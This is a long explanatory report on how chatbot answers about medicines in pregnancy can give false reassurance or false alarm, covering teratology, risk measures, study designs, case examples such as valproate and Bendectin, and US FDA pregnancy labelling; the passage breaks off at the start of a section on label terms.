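# Errors in chatbot answers about medicines in pregnancy: false reassurance, false alarm and how to weigh them

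## How medicines can affect a pregnancy and how the risk is measured

People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT whether they can take a medicine while pregnant. A correct answer draws on teratology, the study of how development before birth goes wrong. A teratogen is an agent that can disturb the development of an embryo or fetus at a given dose and time. For example, a drug that causes a malformation in the seventh week of pregnancy may not cause it in the twentieth. Some medicines are teratogens, as are alcohol and certain infections.

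Few pregnant women take a known teratogen. *Prescription Medication Use During Pregnancy and Postpartum in Sweden 2007 to 2022* (Whaites Heinonen, Smew and colleagues, 2026) covers the records of 1.76 million pregnancies. In the first trimester, 0.10% of the women filled a prescription for a recognised structural teratogen (one that changes how an organ or limb forms) and 0.48% for a suspected one. Valproate, an epilepsy drug, was the most common recognised teratogen. Of the twenty medicines women received most often in pregnancy, eight were in the Swedish safety class for drugs with robust evidence of safety. The other twelve were in a class for drugs with missing data, or with mild to moderate risks at particular times. So a typical question about a medicine in pregnancy concerns a drug whose risk is small or poorly known.

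### Baseline, relative and absolute risk

The baseline risk is the chance of a birth defect or other bad outcome in a pregnancy without exposure to the medicine in question. For birth defects, it is about 3 in 100 according to MotherToBaby, a free US information service. *Data and Statistics on Birth Defects*, from the US public health agency CDC, gives 1 in 33. Teratologists usually use "birth defects" here to mean major ones, such as a heart malformation that may need surgery. The baseline risk of miscarriage is higher, at roughly 10 to 20 in 100 known pregnancies.

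Researchers usually report a drug's effect as a relative risk, which is the risk of an outcome with the drug divided by the risk without it. The absolute risk is the chance that the outcome occurs. Subtracting one from the relative risk and multiplying the result by the risk without the drug gives the increase in absolute risk, which can be stated as extra cases per 1,000 pregnancies.

Suppose a hypothetical drug doubles the risk of a particular heart defect that normally affects 1 baby in 1,000. That means one extra case for every 1,000 women who take it, and the total for all birth defects rises from about 30 in 1,000 to about 31. If a second hypothetical drug doubles the risk of all major defects together, the total rises from about 30 in 1,000 to about 60, which is about 30 extra cases. It is accurate to say of either drug that it "doubles the risk" and that "most babies are fine". A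 reader who hears only that the risk doubles will probably be too frightened of the first drug, and one who hears only that most babies are fine may be too relaxed about the second.

### Timing, dose and route

Clinicians date a pregnancy from the first day of the last menstrual period, about two weeks before conception. A woman who counts from conception will get a figure about two weeks lower, which can place an exposure in the wrong stage of pregnancy.

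The first two weeks after conception (weeks 3 and 4 by the clinical count) are the "all or none" period. The embryo has not yet implanted and does not share the mother's blood supply. A very harmful exposure can end the pregnancy, often before the woman knows she is pregnant. If the exposure damages only a few cells, the embryo can generally recover, and MotherToBaby's specialists do not expect birth defects. They add that there are important exceptions. A drug that stays in the body for weeks is one, because it will still be there when the organs form.

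Organ formation takes up most of the rest of the first trimester, which ends at 13 weeks and 6 days, and most birth defects arise then. Different parts of the body form at different times. The lip forms at around 6 to 9 weeks, so a drug that can cause a cleft lip is a danger in those weeks, and at 20 weeks the risk of a cleft is very low. The ears also form in the first trimester, but an exposure in the second or third can still damage hearing. MotherToBaby calls this a functional defect, meaning that the part looks normal but works badly. Some types of intellectual disability are also functional defects, and they can arise at any point in pregnancy. Later exposures can also slow growth or bring on an early delivery.

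Medicines taken near birth can affect the newborn or disrupt the changes that must happen at birth. A baby whose mother took opioids regularly until delivery may go through withdrawal. Ibuprofen and related painkillers taken late in pregnancy can narrow a blood vessel near the baby's heart that has to stay open until birth.

The risk also depends on the dose. Women who take higher daily doses of valproate are more likely to have a baby with malformations than women who take lower ones. How the drug enters the body matters too. Isotretinoin, an acne drug taken as a capsule, is a potent teratogen. Creams with related compounds put far less of the drug into the blood, though doctors still advise against them in pregnancy as a precaution. The length of exposure and the genetic susceptibility of the fetus also make a difference, according to the University of Hawaii textbook chapter *Teratogens*.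 Someone who asks only "is this drug safe in pregnancy?" provides almost none of this information.

### How researchers study medicines in pregnancy

Randomised trials are the usual way to learn what a drug does, but drug companies seldom include pregnant women in them. Winterfeld, Hodson and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating medication risks in pregnancy*, trace this to thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness. By 1961 it was clear that the drug caused severe limb defects, and companies began keeping pregnant women, and most women who might become pregnant, out of trials. This avoids harm during trials but leaves later patients with little evidence. According to CDC's *Medicine and Pregnancy*, fewer than 10% of the medicines approved since 1980 have enough information to determine their safety in pregnancy. That figure comes from a 2011 review and is probably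 somewhat out of date. Whaites Heinonen and colleagues point to robust evidence from the past decade on several groups of drugs, including medicines for nausea and epilepsy.

Without trials, researchers rely on several weaker kinds of evidence. One is animal testing. Before a drug goes on sale, its maker gives it to pregnant animals, often at doses far above the human one, so any harm seen at those doses may not be relevant to patients. Effects also differ between species. Thalidomide malforms the limbs of rabbits but has little effect on those of rats and mice, so finding no harm in one species does not guarantee that a drug is safe in humans.

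Once the drug is on sale, a pregnancy registry can enrol women who take it, ideally before anyone knows how the pregnancy will end, and compare their babies with others. But a registry may be too small to show whether the drug causes a rare defect. For the invented heart defect above, a registry of 500 women would expect half a case if the drug had no effect and one case if it doubled the risk, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. For rare defects, researchers therefore often use a case-control study, in which they identify babies with and without the defect and ask both groups of mothers what they took. This needs far fewer people, but it relies on the mothers' memory, and a mother whose child has a malformation may try harder to remember what she took.

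Cohort studies follow large groups of pregnancies, and the largest use national registers. In Sweden, every resident has a personal number, which lets researchers link the birth register to a register of all prescriptions dispensed by pharmacies since July 2005. Whaites Heinonen and colleagues used this link to count medicines, and others use such links to compare the children. The registers don't show whether a woman took the medicine she was dispensed. They also omit medicines bought over the counter, which is surely why paracetamol (acetaminophen) appears in only 3.8% of the pregnancies. The birth register starts at 22 weeks (28 for stillbirths before July 2008), so early miscarriages caused by a drug would not appear in it.

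Teratology information services, many of them publicly funded, are another source of evidence. Their specialists advise patients and clinicians about exposures in pregnancy, and many services later ask how the pregnancy ended. Because the caller reports the exposure before the outcome is known, the outcome can't bias her memory, and the specialist can record the dose and the week. The numbers for any one drug are small, so European centres pool their cases through a network. Women who call may also differ from women who don't.

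All of these human studies share a weakness because women who take a drug differ from those who do not, starting with the reason for taking it. Confounding by indication means blaming a drug for an effect of the illness it was taken for, or of something that accompanies that illness. As an invented example, suppose an illness raises the chance of a bad outcome from 2 in 100 to 4 in 100, and a drug for it has no effect on the pregnancy. Suppose also that 80% of women who take the drug have the illness, compared with 10% of those who do not. The outcome would then occur in 3.6 in 100 women who take the drug and 2.2 in 100 who do not, a relative risk of about 1.6 that is due entirely to the illness.

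Researchers can limit the comparison to women with the illness, some treated and some not. This helps, but doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the groups still differ in severity.

In a sibling comparison, researchers instead compare children of the same mother, one exposed to the drug before birth and one not. Because the children share a mother, much of their home and about half of the genes that vary between people, the comparison removes much of the effect of the mother's lifelong illnesses and of conditions that run in the family. It does not remove the effect of anything that changed between the pregnancies. If she took the drug in one pregnancy because she was more ill that time, researchers again cannot easily separate the effects of the illness from those of the drug.

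Sibling comparisons are also biased towards finding no effect. Only families in which the siblings' exposure differs contribute to the result, so mistakes in the records matter more than they would in an ordinary cohort. If a mother took the drug in both pregnancies but her record shows it in only one, the analysis treats one exposed sibling as unexposed, which shrinks the estimate. Using so few families also widens the margin of error. A sibling study that finds no effect is therefore decent evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one.

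### Who takes medicines, and whom they ask

About 9 in 10 pregnant women in the United States take some medicine and about 7 in 10 take a prescription one, according to CDC figures based on data through 2008. Use has grown since. In Sweden, the share of women with at least one prescription during pregnancy rose from 57.1% in 2007 to 67.5% in 2022, and the share with five or more different medicines rose from 7.7% to 12.9%. Older mothers account for part of the increase. The estimates that Winterfeld and colleagues collected from different countries range from 27% to 93%, so widely that the studies almost certainly counted different things.

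Many of these women will have access to a chatbot. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for health. The share was 44% among those aged 18 to 29 and 40% among those aged 30 to 49, the ages at which people have children. Of all adults surveyed, 22% said they use chatbots for information about treatments and 18% for topics they are uncomfortable talking about. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that 29% use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In *More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026), a poll for Merck Manuals, a publisher that has its own AI search tool, 26% said they ask about side effects or dosage.

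Figures on pregnant women themselves are scarcer. In *Associations between pregnant women's attitudes toward, and literacy in, artificial intelligence*, Cevik (2026) surveyed 423 pregnant women at one Turkish university hospital during 2025. Of these, 54.4% had used AI during the pregnancy, most often ChatGPT. Cevik used a convenience sample and asked about any use of AI, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how many pregnant women ask AI about medicines.

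The specialist services are good but small relative to demand. MotherToBaby answered 29,449 questions in the year, free, by phone, text, email or chat, according to its *Impact Report 2025 Highlights*. About a quarter came from healthcare providers. The total is less than one question for every hundred of the roughly 3.6 million annual births in the United States. The service's website, which has fact sheets on more than 300 exposures, had 3.8 million visits.

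Its German counterpart, the Embryotox centre in Berlin, takes about 12,000 requests for advice a year and publishes fact sheets on about 400 drugs. Each sheet gives the overall risk as a colour code, the evidence for early and for later pregnancy, and any better alternatives. The site had 5.1 million visits in 2024. *Use of the Online Portal “Embryotox” in Routine Health Care* (Onken, Beck and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a questionnaire on these pages, which 14,562 visitors completed. Although the centre wrote the sheets for professionals, three quarters of the respondents were patients. Two thirds of all respondents said that the sheet had changed their view of the risk, and 22% of those with a specific treatment in mind considered changing it. People who fill in questionnaires are not typical visitors, but a page about a drug evidently can influence a treatment decision, and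 a chatbot's reply presumably can too.

Information about medicines in pregnancy was unreliable long before chatbots. Winterfeld and colleagues cite studies in which both women and their clinicians overestimated the risk of malformations, while the CDC warns that many websites list medicines as "safe" without enough evidence. A chatbot can repeat either mistake. An answer gives false reassurance if it understates a medicine's risk in the user's situation, including by leaving out a needed warning. It raises a false alarm if it overstates the risk, which may lead the user to stop or refuse a treatment that does more good than harm.

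## False reassurance and false alarm: what each wrong answer costs

Whether an answer gives false reassurance or raises a false alarm depends on the evidence at the time and on the woman's situation: her dose, the week of pregnancy, the illness she is treating and whether she has already taken the drug. It does not depend on how the pregnancy turns out. Most women who take valproate have a baby without a malformation, but a chatbot that told them the drug was harmless would still have given false reassurance. Some women who are correctly told that their medicine adds no risk will have an affected baby, because every pregnancy carries a baseline risk.

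False reassurance and false alarm can each come from what an answer states (an error of commission) or from what it leaves out (an error of omission). "Valproate is fine in pregnancy" is false reassurance by commission. An answer about ibuprofen at 32 weeks that covers only malformations is false reassurance by omission, because the danger at that stage is to a blood vessel near the baby's heart. False alarm can also come from omission. For example, if an answer gives valproate's malformation rates correctly but does not mention that stopping it suddenly can bring on seizures, the reader may stop taking her tablets that night.

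A wrong answer does physical harm only if it changes what a woman does. The expected harm is the chance that she acts on the answer, multiplied by the extra chance of a bad outcome if she does and by how bad that outcome is. After false reassurance she may start a drug, stay on it, or become pregnant while taking it. After a false alarm she may stop a drug, skip doses, switch to something worse or end the pregnancy. Researchers have measured parts of this chain but rarely all of it. The Embryotox survey recorded how many visitors considered changing a treatment, but not what they then did. Winterfeld and colleagues call the direct effects of distorted information "relatively unexplored". Most available figures therefore describe women who took or stopped a drug for any reason, only some of whom will have acted on a wrong answer.

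### False reassurance: valproate and isotretinoin

Valproate treats epilepsy and bipolar disorder, and some doctors prescribe it to prevent migraine. *Monotherapy treatment of epilepsy in pregnancy*, a Cochrane review, pools 31 cohort studies with 3,018 children whose mothers took valproate as their only epilepsy drug. Of these children, 9.8% had a major malformation. Studies based on routine health records put the figure at 9.7%. That is about 7 more cases per 100 than among children of women who had no epilepsy and took no medication. The malformations include spina bifida and other neural tube defects, cleft lip and palate, and defects of the heart, kidneys and limbs.

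*Use of Phenytoin, Phenobarbital Carbamazepine, Levetiracetam Lamotrigine and Valproate in Pregnancy* cites Finnish birth records in which the malformation rate with valproate was 9.5% at doses up to 1,500 mg a day and 23.8% at higher doses. But the European Medicines Agency reviewed the evidence in 2014 and could not establish any dose below which the risk disappears, according to *Latest clinical recommendations on valproate use for migraine prophylaxis in women*. A chatbot that tells a woman valproate is safe because her dose is low would therefore be giving false reassurance.

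Valproate's effects on the child's development are probably more common than the malformations, though harder to count. Mbizvo, Bucci and colleagues (2024), in *Morbidity and mortality risks associated with valproate withdrawal in young adults*, cite a rate of 30–40% for neurodevelopmental disorders. The figure depends heavily on the definition. *Sodium valproate in pregnancy* reports autistic-like traits in around 40% of exposed children but a diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder in around 4%. *Valproate MHRA Guidance* describes IQ tests of children whose mothers had taken different epilepsy drugs, given by researchers who did not know which drug each child had been exposed to. Children exposed to valproate scored lower than those exposed to lamotrigine, carbamazepine or phenytoin. Since all the mothers took epilepsy drugs, their epilepsy is unlikely to explain the gap.

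*Risk of early neurodevelopmental disorders associated with in utero exposure to valproate* covers 1.7 million French children. Those exposed to valproate had 3.7 times the rate of early developmental disorders, even though follow-up averaged only 3.6 years, which is too short for many diagnoses. The increase was greatest after exposure in the second or third trimester. So if a woman asks about valproate at 20 weeks, an answer that the organs have formed and the danger has passed is badly wrong.

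Isotretinoin, the acne drug, is even more dangerous in early pregnancy. *Evaluating awareness, knowledge and practice of healthcare professionals* cites an estimate that about 26% of exposed pregnancies lead to a characteristic pattern of defects of the brain, face, heart and thymus. The drug also raises the risk of miscarriage, and even a short exposure is dangerous. If a chatbot tells a woman trying to conceive that she can finish the pack, almost no benefit offsets that risk, because severe acne is distressing but its treatment can be delayed or changed.

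### False alarm: stopping a treatment that works

Depression is the best-studied example, and the evidence conflicts. *Relapse of Major Depression During Pregnancy in Women Who Maintain or Discontinue* (Cohen, Altshuler and colleagues, 2006) followed 201 pregnant women at three specialist psychiatric centres in the United States. All had a history of major depression, had been well for at least three months before their last period, and were taking an antidepressant or had recently stopped. Interviewers who did not know each woman's treatment plan assessed her roughly monthly. Depression returned in 26% of the 82 women who kept taking their medication and 68% of the 65 who stopped. After allowing for the timing of relapses and some differences between the groups, the relapse rate was five times as high in the women who stopped (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 9.1).

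The women chose whether to stop, so the groups may have differed in other ways; those who stopped were more often single, for example. Still, women with worse illness usually stay on treatment, which would tend to make stopping look safer than it is. The patients were also unusually ill, which is a bigger problem. They had been depressed on and off for 15 years on average, and 44% had had at least five earlier episodes.

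A later study recruited 778 women with a history of depression from ordinary obstetric settings and found no clear difference in the risk of a new episode between those who took antidepressants and those who did not. The hazard ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.51 to 1.50), so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Women with four or more earlier episodes had about twice the risk, whether or not they took medication.

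Cesta, Reutfors and colleagues (2024), in *Postpartum Psychiatric Outcomes and Sick Leave After Discontinuing SSRI or SNRI*, studied 27,773 Swedish women on common antidepressants, excluding those with severe or additional psychiatric conditions. Nearly half stopped during pregnancy, and they fared no worse after the birth than those who continued. In the first 90 days after the birth, 0.4% of those who stopped and 0.5% of those who continued were hospitalised for psychiatric reasons. However, the study didn't measure relapses during pregnancy. Cesta and colleagues also think that women who stopped, became ill and restarted before the birth were probably counted as having continued, which would hide some of the harm of stopping.

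More recent US figures suggest the opposite. *Contemporary Patterns and Outcomes of Antidepressant Discontinuation in Pregnancy* (Zafman, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the insurance claims of 1,462 women who entered pregnancy on an antidepressant. About 18% filled no prescription during pregnancy, and another 65% had a gap of more than 60 days. In the first month of pregnancy, 58 per 1,000 of the women who stopped or interrupted treatment had a mental health emergency, compared with 37 per 1,000 of those who continued. In the ninth month, the rates were 59 and 29 per 1,000. The two groups had similar rates of such emergencies before pregnancy, so a difference in severity is a less likely explanation.

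*Antidepressant discontinuation before or during pregnancy and risk of psychiatric emergency*, a Danish study, sums up five earlier comparisons: two found more relapses after stopping, two found no clear benefit from continuing and one found fewer relapses after stopping. Stopping is probably dangerous for women with severe or recurrent depression and much less so for those with mild illness. The same false alarm about an antidepressant can therefore do very little harm to one user and put another in hospital, and a chatbot cannot distinguish between them if it has not asked about their history.

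Diagnosis matters for other psychiatric drugs too. *Risk of Relapse in Psychotic and Bipolar Disorders After Prenatal Antipsychotic Discontinuation* reports a severe relapse rate 1.6 times as high among women with psychotic disorders who stopped their antipsychotic during pregnancy, with an interval that only just excludes no effect (1.01 to 2.54). The estimate for bipolar disorder was 1.0, but it is weak evidence because fewer than 100 women in that group stopped during pregnancy.

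Asthma is a clearer case. A severe attack can reduce the oxygen supply to mother and fetus, and doctors generally advise women to keep using their preventer inhalers throughout pregnancy. The protection fades gradually after a woman stops, so one who stops out of fear may feel well for a while and conclude she never needed the inhaler.

A warning about one epilepsy drug can cause false alarm about others. In the French study, the only drug besides valproate consistently linked to developmental disorders was pregabalin, and its link was much weaker than valproate's. A woman on lamotrigine who reads that "epilepsy drugs harm the baby's brain" may risk seizures to avoid a danger that comes mainly from valproate.

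### Exaggerated risk and wanted pregnancies

Some women end a pregnancy because they fear the effects of an exposure. In MDedge's *Patient Perception of Teratogenic Risk*, Gideon Koren, who founded the Toronto teratology information service Motherisk, describes what led his team to study this. Many callers were considering a termination, some on their doctor's advice, even though the drugs they had taken do not cause malformations.

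In a study published in 1989, the team asked 80 women who consulted the service to rate the likelihood of a major malformation from 0% to 100%. Women exposed only to something the team classed as harmless, such as acetaminophen or a dental X-ray, put the risk at about 24%, which is roughly eight times the baseline and close to the risk with thalidomide. After counselling, their estimate fell to about 14.5% and they were less inclined to end the pregnancy.

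The study was small, and women who call such a service are probably more worried than most. A similar study at the same service found a lower starting estimate, 15.7%, among women exposed to harmless drugs and chemicals. But even the estimate after counselling was nearly five times the true risk. If chatbot users start from a similar belief, "there isn't enough data to say it's safe" will leave their fear intact or add to it. For a well-studied drug, that answer is a false alarm because it leaves out the existing evidence.

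No one knows how many pregnancies end this way. A Greek report that Koren cites estimated that fear of radioactive fallout led to the termination of 23% of early pregnancies in Athens in May 1986, the month after the Chernobyl accident.

### What happened when Bendectin disappeared

Bendectin was a morning-sickness tablet that combined doxylamine, an antihistamine, with pyridoxine (vitamin B6). At its peak, up to a quarter of pregnant women in the United States took it. Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues (2014), in *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy*, tell its history from inside the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). From the late 1960s, letters in medical journals linked the drug to birth defects. Newspapers reported the claims, and law firms advertised for clients. In 1980 an FDA committee reviewed 13 studies. Eleven had found no association and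 two had found a weak one, and the committee concluded unanimously that the data did not show a link. By 1983 the manufacturer faced more than 300 lawsuits. It was paying $10 million a year for insurance, against about $13 million in income from the drug, and took Bendectin off the market.

If the drug had been causing many birth defects, the national rate should have fallen after it was withdrawn, but the rate in 1985–1987 was the same as in 1978–1980. How much this proves depends on the size of the effect. With a quarter of women taking it, a drug that doubled the risk of all defects would have raised the national rate by 25%, and withdrawing it would have caused an obvious drop. A drug that raised the risk by 10% would have raised the national rate by only 2.5%, and a drop that small would be easy to miss.

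Hospital admissions for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy rose from 7 per 1,000 live births in 1974–1980 to 15 or 16 per 1,000 in 1981–1987. The later period starts two years before the withdrawal, so the loss of the drug can't explain all of the rise, though bad publicity may already have reduced its use. Some women reportedly had abortions because they feared they had harmed the fetus. The United States had no approved drug for the condition for about 30 years, until the FDA approved the same combination under the name Diclegis.

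There is a serious counterargument about how much women lost from the false alarm over Bendectin. Navindra Persaud, a Toronto physician who obtained unpublished trial data, says nobody has proved that the drug works, according to MDedge's *Unpublished study on Bendectin prompts questions on hidden data*. He has no special concern about its safety. If he is right, the alarm was still false but did women less harm. Koren, who often tells the Bendectin story as a warning, disclosed in The Hospitalist's *Combatting misperceptions in prenatal exposures* that he had been a paid consultant to the maker of Diclegis.

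A milder alarm followed in 2019, when a large observational study again linked the combination to malformations. Panchaud, Cleary and colleagues replied for the European network of teratology services in *The risk of questioning the safety of drugs considered safe in pregnancy* (2022). They argue that increases in relative risk of 1% to 10% can easily come from errors in prescription and diagnosis records and do not justify a change in practice. Even a true increase of 10% would add only about 3 cases to the 30 expected in 1,000 pregnancies. They also warn that women who avoid doxylamine will probably take something with less safety data.

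### How the two errors compare

| | False reassurance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | From no effect to miscarriage, malformation or lifelong disability | From needless worry to a seizure, a severe relapse or the loss of a wanted pregnancy |
| Reversibility | Surgery can repair some malformations; developmental harm is usually permanent | Treatment can often be restarted; a death or a termination is final |
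| Who bears it | Mainly the child, then the family | First the mother, and through her illness the fetus |
| Visibility | A malformation is visible at birth; a developmental disorder may take years to appear | Low, because a relapse looks like the illness itself |
| Time to correct it | Sometimes only days in early pregnancy | Often days or weeks, but little time after abruptly stopping an epilepsy drug |

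People tend to notice the harm from false reassurance more than the harm from false alarm. When a baby has a malformation, parents and doctors look for a cause and readily suspect the drug. When a woman relapses after stopping her antidepressant, they blame the depression. If a false alarm leads a woman to end her pregnancy, nobody learns that the baby would have been healthy. A developer who relies on complaints and lawsuits will therefore hear about false reassurance more often than about false alarm. But false reassurance can also stay hidden for years. Valproate went on sale in 1967 and, by the estimates Mbizvo and colleagues cite, has since affected some 17,000 to 30,000 births.

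The more common harm can also be the less severe one. If 1,000 women like those in Cohen's study stopped their antidepressants, the study's relapse rates imply about 420 extra relapses. If 1,000 women took valproate instead of no drug, there would be about 70 extra babies with major malformations, plus many children with developmental problems. Most of the relapses would be treatable but most of the children's disabilities would not, so we can't rank the two errors just by counting cases.

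### Before a dose, after one and during long treatment

Before the first dose, a woman can still wait, choose a better-studied drug or delay pregnancy. False reassurance does the most damage at this stage, because a correct warning could have prevented the whole exposure. A false alarm does little harm if the complaint is minor, but a lot if she leaves a serious infection or very high blood pressure untreated.

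A woman who has already taken a drug needs to know how large the risk is, whether she should take any more, and what follow-up can find. For isotretinoin, "This drug causes severe birth defects" is an excellent answer for someone who has not yet taken it. Someone who took it for a week before a positive test must stop at once, but she also needs to hear that most exposed babies do not have the typical defects. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age*, based on German insurance records, reported major malformations in 6 of 138 exposed live-born children, or about 4%. That is far below the 26% estimate, but it excludes miscarriages and terminations and includes some pregnancies in which the exposure was uncertain. In *Usefulness and limitations of Chat GPT in getting information on teratogenic drugs*, Han (2025) compared ChatGPT's information on isotretinoin with the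 literature and found that it described the drug's dangers in general without addressing the woman's own exposure. Han warned that such answers could lead to unnecessary terminations.

Stopping a long-term treatment is a medical intervention with risks. The woman's illness may return, and with some drugs a sudden stop is more dangerous than a gradual one. The fetus has already had some exposure, so stopping now prevents less harm than never starting would have. How much less depends on which parts of the fetus's body the drug affects and when they develop.

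### "When in doubt, say avoid"

There is a good case for having a chatbot advise against any medicine whose safety in pregnancy is uncertain. Harm to a fetus can be lifelong, whereas a week with a blocked nose does a woman very little harm. A habit of avoiding poorly studied drugs in pregnancy would have prevented many of the injuries from thalidomide. A chatbot also often lacks the dose, the week of pregnancy and the diagnosis. "Avoid it for now" is good advice for a new herbal sleep aid or a cosmetic acne treatment that the user hasn't started.

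The rule works there because doing without the product is safe. It fails when the illness is dangerous, because not taking the medicine may also cause harm, and "avoid" accounts only for the risk of taking it. Winterfeld and colleagues name lupus, diabetes and inflammatory bowel disease as conditions in which stopping a medicine may endanger the fetus more than the medicine does.

The rule would also apply to far too many drugs, because most medicines lack good pregnancy data. A chatbot that followed it would say "avoid" to nearly everyone, and users could not tell its warning about isotretinoin from its warning about an antihistamine. Following the rule can also push women towards worse substitutes, as Panchaud and colleagues fear with doxylamine. To a woman who has already taken the drug, "avoid" suggests only that she has done something terrible.

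A chatbot has better grounds for advising a user to wait if she has not started the drug, her condition is minor or has a well-studied alternative treatment, and a short delay is safe. If any of these is in doubt, the chatbot should ask about it or direct her to someone who can decide promptly.

### Valproate: the hard case

Valproate is dangerous both to continue and to stop suddenly, so no simple rule covers it. It is the most effective drug for the idiopathic generalised epilepsies, which affect about a third of people with epilepsy. Regulators now restrict it heavily but still allow exceptions, because for some women nothing else works.

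*Sodium valproate in pregnancy* cites figures from EURAP, an international registry of epilepsy drugs in pregnancy. Tonic-clonic seizures, in which a person loses consciousness and convulses, occurred in 16% of the women who stayed on valproate, 29% of those who switched to another drug and 33% of those who stopped. These seizures can injure or kill the mother and deprive the fetus of oxygen. The women were not randomised, but the large differences suggest that switching in mid-pregnancy gives only limited protection.

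Mbizvo and colleagues studied valproate withdrawal more broadly, using the health records of more than 14,000 people with epilepsy aged 16 to 54, most of them in the United States. They matched women who came off valproate with similar women who stayed on it and followed both groups for five years. Of those who came off it, 47% visited an emergency department, compared with 41% of those who stayed on it. Hospital admission (40% against 37%) and new depression (13% against 10%) were also more common among those who came off it. Deaths did not increase. The study was not limited to pregnancy and included people who switched drugs under medical care, so it probably understates the danger of stopping suddenly without medical help.

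In preference studies cited by Mbizvo and colleagues, women with epilepsy who could become pregnant tended to accept a 5% lower chance of a year without seizures in return for a 1% lower risk of fetal abnormality. If changing drugs offered that trade-off, many would want to do it before conceiving, when they have months to switch gradually and check that the new drug controls their seizures.

A woman who asks a chatbot after a positive pregnancy test no longer has those months. If it tells her to keep taking the drug because her doctor prescribed it, she doesn't learn of a risk to the child that grows with further exposure. If it tells her to stop immediately and she does, she could have a seizure within days. She should keep taking her tablets for now and contact her epilepsy team the same day, so that a specialist can decide whether to lower the dose, change the drug or continue it.

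## Pregnancy risk labels and how they change

Most advice about a medicine in pregnancy is based on its label, the official prescribing information that a regulator approves. Labels differ between countries and change as evidence accumulates. An answer is stale if it was right under an earlier label or guideline but is wrong now. It gives false reassurance if regulators have since tightened the warning, and raises a false alarm if they have relaxed it. Chatbots are trained on text written over decades and in many countries, so they can easily make either mistake.

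### The US letters

In 1979 the FDA began requiring drug companies to assign most prescription drugs to one of five pregnancy categories. The criteria below come from the FDA's *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2008), a proposal to abolish the categories.

| Letter | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A | Adequate studies in pregnant women showed no risk to the fetus in the first trimester, and there was no evidence of risk later |
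| B | Animal studies showed no risk and there were no adequate human studies; or animal studies showed harm but adequate human studies did not |
| C | Animal studies showed harm, there were no adequate human studies, and the benefits might be acceptable despite the risk; or there were no animal studies and no adequate human ones |
| D | There was evidence of risk to the human fetus, but the benefits might be acceptable despite it |
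| X | There was animal or human evidence of harm to the fetus, and the risk clearly outweighed any possible benefit |

The criteria for the letters don't form a scale of danger, although many people read them that way. Category C caused the most confusion. It covered drugs that had harmed animal fetuses and also drugs that nobody had tested in pregnant animals or properly studied in pregnant women. In the early 2000s, it held more than 60% of all products with a letter, so readers could not tell from the most common letter whether anyone had ever seen a problem.

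Categories C, D and X also took account of a drug's benefits, so a drug in C or D could be as risky to the fetus as one in X. *Prevalence of prescribing in pregnancy using the Irish primary care research network*, which sorts Irish prescriptions by the FDA letters, lists the benzodiazepine sedatives diazepam and alprazolam in D but temazepam and flurazepam, which are also benzodiazepines, in X. Temazepam and flurazepam are sleeping pills, and the FDA presumably thought that better sleep could not justify any risk to a fetus. A woman who looked up temazepam after taking it for two nights would have found it in the same category as isotretinoin.

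The standard wording that went with each letter made things worse. Labels had to say that the drug should be used in pregnancy "only if clearly needed" both for category A drugs, the best studied of all, and for category C drugs with no studies.

At a public hearing in 1997, participants told the FDA that doctors relied on the letters because they seemed simple. They also complained that labels dealt almost entirely with whether to prescribe a drug and rarely with what to do after an accidental exposure. About half of pregnancies were unplanned, and some women were deciding whether to end a pregnancy because of something they had already taken. In 2009 a research firm interviewed 54 health professionals for the agency. According to the FDA's *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2014), many relied almost entirely on the letter, which they often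 got from a secondary source without opening the label.

### The narrative format

That 2014 document is the final rule that replaced the letters with written text in three subsections: Pregnancy, Lactation, and Females and Males of Reproductive Potential. The last covers pregnancy testing, contraception and fertility. The rule took effect on 30 June 2015, with a phase-in for existing drugs.

The Pregnancy subsection always contains a risk summary. If the drug is contraindicated in pregnancy, the summary must begin with that. For any drug that reaches the bloodstream, the summary also gives the US baseline rates of major birth defects and miscarriage. Human evidence comes next, then animal evidence, then any risk suggested by how the drug works. If human studies show a higher risk of some outcome, the company must compare the risk in women exposed to the drug with the risk in women who have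 the same illness but did not take it. This reduces confounding by indication. If the risk in unexposed women with the illness is not known, the company uses the risk in the general population instead. If human data are missing or inconclusive, the company must say so.

The subsection's other parts, which appear only when there is information to put in them, give details that a letter category could not. They include contact details for a pregnancy registry, a description of the studies, and "Clinical Considerations", which covers the danger the illness itself poses to mother and fetus, dose changes during pregnancy, and effects on labour or the newborn.

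The narrative format is more accurate than the letters but slower to use, and it has gaps. The final rule dropped the 2008 proposal's heading on inadvertent exposure. The FDA's *Questions and Answers Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule* explains that the risk is the same whether or not the exposure was intentional. That is true for the fetus, but a woman who has already taken the medicine faces a different decision. Companies whose drugs were approved before 30 June 2001 had to delete the letter but did not have to write a new narrative, and the rule does not cover medicines sold without a prescription. The FDA did not estimate the rule's health benefits because it had no information on how better labels would change what doctors do.

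In *Prescribed medicines among pregnant women attending health facilities in Eritrea* (Abdu, Idrisnur and colleagues, 2026), two researchers read the US narratives for the medicines prescribed to 740 pregnant women and sorted each medicine into "safe", "cautious" or "contraindicated". They classed two prescriptions for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin as "contraindicated", although the US label does not contraindicate it in pregnancy. A chatbot that reduces a narrative to one word can make the same mistake.

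The team also compared its three tiers with the old letter categories. The two systems agreed on 96.7% of the medicines, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.486. Most of the prescriptions were for iron and folic acid, amoxicillin or paracetamol, which both systems rate as low-risk, so nearly all the disagreement was about the few drugs for which a woman would most need a reliable answer.

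### Contraindicated, not recommended, insufficient data, compatible

Labels and guidelines use these four terms for different situations, but a hurried reader may take any of the first three to mean "dangerous".

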